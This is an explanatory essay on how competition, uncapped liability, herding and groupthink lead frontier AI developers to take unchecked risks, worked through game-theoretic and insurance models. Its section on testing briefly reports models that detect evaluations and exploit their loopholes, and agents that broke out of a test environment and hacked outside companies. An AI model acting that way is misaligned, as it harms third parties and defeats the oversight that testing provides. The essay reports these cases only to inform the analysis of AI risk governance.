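# How competition, herding and groupthink can lead AI developers to take unchecked risks

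## The developers, their decisions and the suspected causes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Roughly a dozen companies fit this description, and each decides largely for itself when to train a more capable system, how to use it in-house and when to sell it. Many researchers, lawmakers and employees of these companies think these decisions carry too much risk. A serious mistake, such as building a system that helps someone make a biological weapon or that its makers can no longer control, would mostly hurt people who had no part in the decision. Economists explain excessive risk-taking by what a firm stands to gain and lose. Researchers who study organisations look at how people inside a firm come to agree that something is safe.

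### Who the developers are

The leading American developers in late 2026 are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which many people still call xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi. According to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, while the five American companies launched or updated at least ten to twelve. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run the models without the company's involvement. Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released open-weight models.

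In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, competitors can overtake a company that waits a few months for better safeguards.

### Where a developer takes a risk

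The first risky decision is to start a training run. Pretraining, the long and expensive opening stage, gives a model most of its general ability, and later stages refine it for particular tasks. A company can't test a model before it exists, so it commits to the run without knowing what it will get. The run also produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, which are worth stealing. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human values and intentions.

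An AI developer's employees use a new model for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Much of this work is AI research, so a model that outsiders have never seen may be writing code for its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public product misbehaves, people notice and the company often fixes it, whereas internal use creates no such outside pressure. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, a rule described in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

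Testing is meant to find dangerous abilities before customers or criminals do, but it has become less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked outside companies.

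The last decision is whether and how to release the model. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a developer that finds the remaining risk unacceptable can add safeguards and assess the model again, halt the release, or recall a model already on the market. It can also release a model gradually or keep it on its own servers. Recall doesn't work once other people have the weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* made this complaint in December 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of its v3.2 model with documentation that mentioned no safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them, and Transformer thought v3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but a more capable model released the same way could not be recalled either.

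### What counts as a check

A check on any of these decisions is a person or rule that can change the decision in time. The most readily available check is internal review, in which a safety team or board can tell managers to wait. The reviewers know the most about the model, but they work for the company that wants to launch it.

Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but the company sets the thresholds itself and can change them unless a law prevents it.

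Outside evaluators do not share in the gain from a launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", staff of an independent body such as the nonprofit METR who have nearly the same access as employees and can verify that the company keeps its safety promises. OpenAI made the same commitment. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the labs have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect intellectual property, and that tests and audits may be unenforceable. An evaluator who finds a problem but cannot delay a launch has to rely on persuasion or publicity.

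Law can require AI developers to keep their risks in check, but American law requires little of them so far. *California SB 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report before it deploys a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework must also cover internal governance and the use of third-party assessors, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. A developer that meets these requirements does not need permission to train or release a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*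 (2026) also finds no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use.

There is even less regulation at the federal level. The accord that the heads of the main American developers signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic co-author was still reworking it at the start of December. Amodei himself now wants regulators to have the power to block the training, internal use and commercial release of models.

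A risk is unchecked when nobody outside the group that gains from going ahead can both see the decision beforehand and stop it. A company can test a model carefully for months and still take an unchecked risk if the only people who read the results are those who want the launch. By this standard, early decisions are the least checked, because training runs and the first weeks of internal use happen out of public view.

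### Four suspected causes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats competitive pressure and organisational failure as separate sources of danger. Both can be divided further, giving four suspected causes.

An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the developer keeps its subscription income and the patients suffer most of the harm. So even a well-informed company with no rivals would accept more risk than the public would.

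In a race, developers gain by finishing before their rivals, which gives them a reason to give up some safety for speed. This gain, called the first-mover advantage, is the extra profit or influence that goes to whoever deploys first. Economists call it a race to the bottom when competition leaves firms less careful than they would jointly choose to be.

Herding means copying others, whether to learn from them or to avoid standing out. A company might treat a rival's uneventful launch as proof that such launches are safe. This copying can grow into an information cascade, in which later actors rationally ignore their own evidence and follow earlier decisions.

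The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for poor decisions that a close-knit group makes because its members want to agree too much to evaluate their options critically. At an AI company, for example, several people in a launch meeting might have doubts but not voice them.

### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI developers. The dilemma is a standard example from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In an illustration with invented numbers, two firms share a market worth 20. If they move at the same speed, each earns 10. If one rushes while the other takes care, the first earns 16 and the second earns 4. Each firm that rushes also raises the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry, which lowers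 each firm's expected earnings by 4.

| | Firm B takes care | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes care** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 12 by rushing and 10 by taking care, so A rushes. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by taking care, so A still rushes. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 2, when both could have had 10 by taking care. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Neither firm has made a reasoning error, but both would do better under a common rule that limits every competing developer at once.

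The table does not include harm to the public. Each firm compares only the 6 it gains in the market by rushing (16 against 10, or 10 against 4) with the 4 it loses through its own haste. If every rushed model also did an expected 50 of harm to bystanders, that harm would be an externality, because neither firm would count it when deciding whether to rush.

Whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they stand to gain and lose. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a two-player race can end in four ways, depending on the payoffs. In one, both players pause. In another, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will not.

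### Seeing the danger or misjudging it

If each firm's haste reduced both firms' payoffs by 7 instead of 4, a firm that rushed would gain 6 in the market but lose 7, whatever its rival did. Two well-informed firms would therefore both take care and earn 10 each. But if both wrongly believed the figure was 4, they would rush, and each would end up with minus 4 (its 10 from the market, less 7 for its own haste and 7 for its rival's).

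Firms may understand the danger and proceed anyway because of what they stand to gain or fear losing. This is the incentive explanation, and it covers externalities and racing. Alternatively, they may proceed because they misjudge the danger. This is the belief explanation, and it includes groupthink. An observer would see the same conduct in both cases. Herding can fall under either explanation. A firm that copies a rival to learn from it may adopt the rival's mistake, while a firm that copies to reassure investors may know that the practice is unsafe.

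The two explanations imply different private opinions. If incentives are to blame, employees should say in confidence that the danger is high and that they would welcome a common rule. If belief is to blame, their confidential estimates should be about as reassuring as the company's public ones. In an intermediate case, called pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group privately disagree with a norm but each believes the others accept it. A confidential survey would then reveal doubts that nobody had raised in meetings.

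More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement in 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement describes every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone. This is the incentive explanation, and the signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, are in a position to know. But they disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, signed although he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. The signatories also selected themselves. Employees who see little danger had no reason to sign, so the list cannot show how common their view is.

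Leaders should also respond to critics differently depending on the cause. Those trapped by incentives can concede a critic's point but answer that a rival would go ahead anyway, while those who misjudge the danger will dispute the point or never hear it because colleagues keep quiet. Complaints from two employees who left Anthropic in 2026 show how hard it is to tell the two causes apart from outside. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Jacob Coxon warned of companies racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", which points to competition. Jon Benton complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", which a company might do because it is under pressure to keep up with rivals or because it thinks it already spends enough.

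A company's response to new evidence is a better test of which cause is at work. If incentives are the cause, an alarming incident changes what people say more than what they do, unless rivals change course too or the expected loss grows large enough to outweigh the market gain. If the cause is an honest mistake, good evidence should correct it, and the company should change course without waiting for others. Groupthink is harder to correct because people explain the incident away. The same is true of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

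Both explanations partly fit Amodei's own case. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, but he changed his mind in 2026, after AI progress sped up and OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. Anthropic then independently delayed a training run by at least six weeks, but he looks to governments and coordination among companies for the larger slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi objects that he explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. The objection seems fair, and it shows that someone can take the general danger seriously and still overrate their own company's ability to handle it.

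The right remedy depends on why the firms rush. In the first version of the game, rushing costs each firm 4, and both firms already know this, so more research on accidents would change nothing. A charge of 3 on any firm that rushes would raise its cost to 7, more than the gain of 6, and both would take care. Liability for damage can work like such a charge, and a common rule can remove the option to rush. In the second version, no charge is necessary, but the firms need outside evaluators, and employees who can object without risking their careers, to correct their estimate of the danger. If the firms agreed on a common rule while they all underestimated the danger, it would bind them all to the wrong limit.

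Real companies may need both kinds of remedy, because incentives can also shape beliefs. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason to accept the more reassuring of two risk estimates, and after enough launches may no longer notice the other.

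## Harms the developer does not pay for

A company that would not have to pay for all the harm it causes can take more risk than the public would accept, even if it is well informed and has no rivals. The amount of extra risk depends on the company's profit, the benefit to users and the share of the harm it would have to pay for.

### A launch that pays the firm and costs the public

An expected value is an average of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The private expected value of a launch covers only the firm's gains and losses, while the social expected value covers everyone's, including the firm's.

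In a hypothetical launch, a firm would earn a profit of $10 billion, and users would gain another $20 billion beyond what they pay. The model has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 billion of harm. A court could order the firm to compensate the victims, but the firm cannot lose more than the $500 billion it owns.

| Expected value, in billions of dollars | The firm | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | +10 | +10 |
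| Benefit to users | 0 | +20 |
| 1% chance of disaster | −5 | −50 |
| **Total** | **+5** | **−20** |

The firm launches because it expects to gain $5 billion, even though the expected loss to people as a whole is $20 billion. Compensation only moves money from the firm to the victims, so it does not reduce the total harm.

### Too much risk or too little

A monopolist does not always take too much risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is mainly about two competing firms, but it begins with a single developer and works out when that developer's interests match the public's. In the model, a new AI system is either safe or unsafe. A safe system earns the firm a profit and benefits its users, while an unsafe one does neither and causes a catastrophe. The firm pays for some or all of the damage.

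Let λ be the probability that the system is unsafe. Measure every amount in multiples of the firm's profit, so that the profit itself is 1. Users gain C, the total harm is D, and the firm's liability is L. In the simplest version, with a single period and no testing, the firm launches if (1 − λ) − λL is greater than zero. The launch benefits society if (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD is greater than zero. These two conditions agree at every level of risk only if

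(D − L) / L = C / 1

The left side is the harm that the firm does not pay for, divided by the harm that it does pay for. The right side is the users' benefit divided by the firm's profit. In the launch example, the left side is 4,500 divided by 500, or 9, and the right side is 20 divided by 10, or 2. The firm escapes a much larger share of the harm than of the benefit, so it is too willing to launch. It would accept any risk of disaster below about 2%, whereas the public should accept only a risk below about 0.6%. (Because an unsafe system brings no profit or benefit in this model, the expected values at a 1% risk change slightly, to +$4.9 billion for the firm and −$20.3 billion for everyone.)

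If the right side is larger, the firm is too cautious. If the firm could and did pay for all $5,000 billion of harm, and the risk were 0.4%, it would expect to lose about $10 billion and would shelve the model. Everyone together would expect to gain about $10 billion from the model, but the firm would bear the whole cost of a disaster and collect only a third of the benefit of success. The firm's interest would match everyone's if its liability were D / (1 + C), which here is about $1,667 billion, a third of the harm but more than three times what the firm owns.

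Choi and colleagues also let the firm delay the launch by one period to test the system. Suppose both periods count equally and the test catches 80% of unsafe systems without false alarms. In the launch example, waiting costs the firm about $10 billion in profit and saves it $4 billion in expected liability, so it launches at once. For society as a whole, waiting costs about $30 billion in lost profit and benefits but prevents $40 billion of expected harm.

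A better test makes waiting more attractive. But if a test caught fewer than half of the unsafe systems, it would not be worth waiting for, either for the firm or for society, and the only choice left would be to launch at once or never. The recent decline in the reliability of AI testing therefore hurts even a developer that wants to be careful. The model also assumes that the firm can prevent further damage by withdrawing an unsafe system after one period, but a company that has published its system's weights cannot do this.

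### Damage beyond what a firm owns

A court cannot take more from a company than it has. Once the possible damages exceed its assets, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger they are. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in a 1986 article.

Being judgment-proof also affects which safeguards a company will buy. In the launch example, a safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $2.5 billion. A safeguard that left the chance at 1% but limited the damage to $1,000 billion would prevent $40 billion of expected harm but save the firm nothing, because it would lose everything it owns either way. So the firm has especially little reason to pay for measures that limit the damage from a disaster.

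Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage. He also describes an opposing effect: prevention can look cheap to a company that expects to go bankrupt, because victims might otherwise take the money it spends on preventing accidents. But when a disaster is very unlikely, the company will probably keep whatever it does not spend, so this opposing effect almost disappears.

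Even a company that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may not have to. Under the negligence standard, a company owes damages only if it took less care than it should have, and Trout notes that courts in practice compare its conduct with the industry's best practices. A developer that follows those practices may owe nothing, even if the practices are inadequate. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay no matter how careful it had been, but victims would still have to show who caused the harm. That may be very hard if many AI agents from different companies contributed to it.

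Liability is weaker still when harm takes years to appear. Asbestos victims brought costly lawsuits decades after exposure, and after that long a responsible company may no longer exist. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, on the mismatch between rare disasters and managers who stay in their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter. A manager can therefore collect the bonus for a launch and leave before anything goes wrong.

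A company may also expect the government to pay part of the cost of a disaster. If officials consider AI vital to the economy or national security, they may rescue the developer or pay for the emergency response. Trout thinks this expectation is becoming more plausible for AI, but his brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that such help was quite limited in that case. A disaster could also turn the government against the industry and lead to stricter rules instead of a rescue.

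### Insurance for AI disasters

Compulsory insurance is a standard remedy for the judgment-proof problem. The insurer charges a premium based on the expected damage, so the developer pays regularly for the risk of a rare, enormous loss and can pay less by taking more care. The law has to require this insurance because a company gains nothing by insuring against losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents may become careless. Insurers counter this by inspecting their clients, refusing to cover dangerous practices and making clients pay part of each loss.

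The insurance available for AI is small compared with the possible harm. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. In the launch example, where victims lose $5,000 billion, a $20 billion policy would raise the amount they could collect from $500 billion to $520 billion.

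Trout finds that a sudden $20 billion liability would be very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Such a liability could quite possibly bankrupt smaller start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, but their investors could panic. A start-up's high valuation is therefore a poor guide to what it could pay its victims, because a disaster could destroy much of that value.

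Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfidence, the industry's shared reputation, and the fact that one company's safety research also benefits its competitors.

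Trout's conclusion holds for disasters of about $20 billion, which he chose because it is roughly the most insurers could cover. No developer could pay for $5 trillion of harm, so the judgment-proof problem remains serious for the largest disasters. His figures on companies date from mid-2025, and he works for a start-up that insures AI, although he states that it did not fund the research.

Trout wants the law to make the few leading developers insure themselves against specific catastrophes for about $2 billion or more each. He would bar them from using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a developer that used one could satisfy the law without any outside scrutiny. He would prefer that the developers jointly own a single insurer. It would have a strong reason to study the risks, inspect its members and pay for safety research, because it would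 bear the losses and have no stake in which member won the most customers.

Such an insurer would still have to set a price. Trout finds that insurers have handled known dangers, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, even when their estimates were uncertain. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI abilities advance quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly, so insurers would have little evidence for setting a price. A premium based on a bad estimate would give developers the wrong incentive, though perhaps a better one than no premium.

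### Safety that customers pay for

Companies also spend money on safety without the threat of a lawsuit, because customers want products that work. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. A chatbot that invents facts is a problem for its users, so a developer that fixed this would win business from its competitors. Some insurers already cover small and medium-sized AI failures, which helps developers reassure business customers. By contrast, if a model escaped during testing and committed crimes against strangers, the victims might not be customers of its developer.

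In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model to study the demand for safety when one AI provider supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. More training data makes such errors less likely. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the chatbot, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then chooses how much further training to pay for, and the agencies compete for customers.

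Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. A business with a safer chatbot loses less money to errors, so it can take sales from its rivals. But the provider may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of its safety training to the businesses. A frontier developer that sells access to its model is in the provider's position. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for either the provider or the businesses raises spending on safety, but a strict minimum cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

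These results apply to everyday errors such as offensive replies and unqualified advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, and the businesses in the model lose money when their chatbots fail. When a failure harms outsiders instead, a buyer has much less reason to pay extra for a safer system. Customer demand can therefore make AI products steadily more reliable while developers neglect the risk of rare disasters.

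Trout sees signs of this neglect in a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% of whom thought safety research should have a higher priority. When the examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, a more everyday problem, about the same share wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. That is plausible, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, not company spending.

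### Reputation and the owners' own exposure

A disaster can cost a company more than the damages a court awards, because customers may leave and governments may restrict the technology. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. A monopolist would bear all of these losses. In an industry with several developers, a careless company shares them with its competitors, so each has less reason to protect the industry's reputation.

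After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a public and regulatory backlash hurt every American nuclear operator. They responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and puts pressure on those that fall short. They also set up a jointly owned insurer that requires membership of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, backed by a government regulator that can revoke licences. But the operators joined forces only after an accident, even though they already had liability insurance.

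Bengio and colleagues list market failures, in which private decisions leave society worse off than it could be, as a separate category of difficulty in managing AI risk. They also discuss the trade-off developers face between speed and safety. Shared reputation and safety research both involve market failures. A developer that pays for a new way to control AI systems may see competitors adopt it for free, so it has less reason to fund the research. Trout expects this to hold back exploratory research most, since it is expensive at the start and its results are easy to copy.

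If a disaster bankrupts a company, its owners lose its future profits along with its current assets. Trout describes research by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of this loss can make a company more careful than the public interest requires if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If weak profits are the greater threat, the company cuts back on safety. Trout considers weak profits the greater threat for many AI start-ups because they lose money and depend on investors who expect fast growth.

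In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent argues that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the economy, yet would never have to compensate anyone if it caused human extinction. The respondent calls this "privatized profits but socialized harms", while noting that each developer's employees are also endangered by other developers' recklessness. Extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would put the lives of the developers' owners at risk too.

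Owners and employees fear for their own lives, which gives them a reason for caution that no court or insurer could. But this fear makes them consider only their own deaths and those of people they care about. If a launch carried a 1% risk of extinction, its owners would face the same 1% risk of death as everyone else, but they would also collect the profit if it went well.

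## Why firms in a race spend less on safety

A developer can avoid a disaster by waiting if it has no rivals. Otherwise, a rival may go ahead and cause the disaster anyway. Economists and philosophers have modeled this situation mathematically, assuming that every developer knows how large the danger is. If firms in such a model still cut back on safety, competition alone is enough to explain it.

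### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't enter into this probability because those teams never finish their AIs.

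A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity can simply be how much they lose when a rival succeeds first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and suggests that they may prefer a rival's success to a disaster, perhaps because the first-mover advantage is modest or a disaster would damage the wider economy.

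Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at total safety, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. That extra percentage point is worth about 0.01, since a win is worth almost 1 and a loss is worth nothing. The team also takes on an extra 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams lower their safety.

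Both teams keep cutting safety until s = 0.5. A win is then worth only 0.5, so another percentage point of the chance of winning would add 0.005 to a team's expected payoff, and the added risk of disaster would subtract the same amount. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. With n teams, s = µ / (en), or 1 (total safety) if that comes to more than 1.

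Teams take more precautions when µ is high, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and the teams take no precautions.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the two-team case, each then sets its safety level at half its capability (s = c/2). Weaker teams cut safety more, so scores range only from 0 to 0.5, while capabilities range from 0 to 1. Because scores are closer together, a team that makes a small cut can overtake twice as many possible rivals as before, which makes cutting more tempting. Only a team at the very top of the capability range still chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

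If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals the gap between their capabilities divided by e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the weaker team could profitably drop some of its own and overtake it. Say e is 1 and the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it knows neither capability, 0.4 if it knows only its own, and 0.2 if it knows both. In the last case the chance of disaster is 80%, so full information is dangerous when the teams are close in capability. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, a leader who knew both could choose 0.8 and cut the chance to 20%.

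The table gives the average chance of disaster according to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with e = 1 throughout.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
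| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

In this model, disaster is never more likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they have that knowledge. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them (e). With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

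In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now know much more. They can test every model their rivals release, but they can't see the models rivals use only in-house. If Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, they are also closely matched, which is dangerous. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real companies.

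### When to launch

In Armstrong's model, teams choose how careful to be. Choi and colleagues study when a single firm should launch its product, and their model becomes a race once a second firm has a similar product.

As before, each firm can launch at once or spend one period testing first. A launch reveals to everyone whether the firm's system is safe, but test results stay private. If both firms launch at once, they split the market equally and each pays half the usual damages if its system is unsafe. A firm that launches alone has the whole market for one period. If its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the rival arrives. This larger share is its first-mover advantage.

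In this model, competition makes firms launch earlier, and so adds risk, only if liability is high enough that an immediate launch would lose money over a single period. Otherwise, two firms that coordinated to maximise their joint profit would also launch at once. The company in the earlier launch example, which could escape most of a $5,000 billion loss, had no reason to wait even without a rival.

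In another invented example, a firm that has the market to itself earns 100 per period from a safe system and pays 11,000 if the system is unsafe. The chance of that is 1%, so launching without a test has an expected result of −11 in the first period (99 − 110). Suppose also that tests never fail, that both periods count equally, and that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these expected profits over the two periods:

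| Share the first mover keeps | Launches alone | Waits while the rival launches | Both launch: each gets | Both wait: each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 43.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 49.5 |
| 60% | 48.4 | 39.6 | 44.0 | 49.5 |
| 70% | 58.3 | 29.7 | 44.0 | 49.5 |

When the first mover keeps 70%, each firm does better by launching, whatever the other does. Launching gets it 58.3 rather than 49.5 if the other waits, and 44.0 rather than 29.7 if the other also launches. Both firms therefore launch and get 44.0 each, when they could have had 49.5 each by waiting. This race to the bottom has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. When the first mover keeps only 55%, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

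At 60%, a firm does better to wait if it expects its rival to wait (49.5 against 48.4) and to launch if it expects its rival to launch (44.0 against 39.6). Both firms waiting and both launching are therefore equilibria, and Choi and colleagues call the worse one, in which both launch, a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. Because each firm launches only because it fears the other will, a credible assurance that the rival would wait would be enough to stop the race. At 70%, a firm that received such an assurance would take advantage of it by launching.

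The fear is stronger because two firms that launch together split the damages. Splitting them makes sense for a faulty product, which does more harm the more customers it has, but less sense for a system that helps one criminal build a weapon, since a model with half the market could do just as much harm. If each firm had to pay the full 11,000 when both launched, each would expect to lose 11. At 60% both firms would then wait, and at 70% one would launch while the other waited.

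### Letting the rival go first

AI systems may share dangerous flaws because their developers use similar methods. In Choi and colleagues' model, this similarity can make a race more likely, because moving first only helps a firm if its rival's product is safe too. If each system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, the chance that both are safe is 25% when their flaws are unrelated and 50% when their flaws are identical. If each has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that both are safe only rises from 98% to 99%, so similarity matters much less for rare dangers.

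But similarity also lets a firm learn from a rival's launch. If the two systems share all their flaws, the firm can find out whether its own system is safe without launching first. This matters when its own tests are poor.

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and a sole seller would lose 100 on an unsafe system and earn 100 per period on a safe one. Tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and a first mover would keep 60% of the market. A firm that launches alone can expect 4, while a rival that waits and watches can expect 16. If both launch, each can expect 10, and if both wait, each can expect about 7. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither launches, even though both would earn more if they launched together.

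Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profit. When a disaster would harm outsiders enough and both periods count about equally, the public is better off if both firms wait, so the firms' wish to exploit each other's experiments would protect the public.

As the danger rises, the typical problem changes from firms racing to firms waiting for their rivals to launch first. When the danger is great enough, no firm would launch untested even if they coordinated. In the version where a sole seller's liability equals one period's profit, a 55% chance of an unsafe system can produce a race to the bottom if the first mover keeps more than about 61% of the market. At a 60% chance, the first mover has to keep more than 75%. Above two-thirds, no first-mover advantage is large enough, although a race driven by fear alone is possible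 at somewhat higher levels of danger.

Better tests make waiting more valuable to the two firms together, but each may still launch early to keep its rival from getting ahead. If an excellent test would have told both firms what they needed to know, they learn nothing useful by launching early, and the only gain is a larger share of the market for the firm that launches first.

### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

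The models agree that two developers are more dangerous than one. They disagree about the third, fourth and tenth.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger. A team suffers from its own low safety only if it wins. Each of two equal teams wins half the time, but each of ten wins only a tenth of the time, so it has less to lose by skimping on safety. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. This is why five such teams are safer than two when µ, the importance of capability, is 10.

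*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that having more firms makes the race riskier. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the paper's model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed. The industry then moves faster and is more likely to cause a disaster when AGI arrives.

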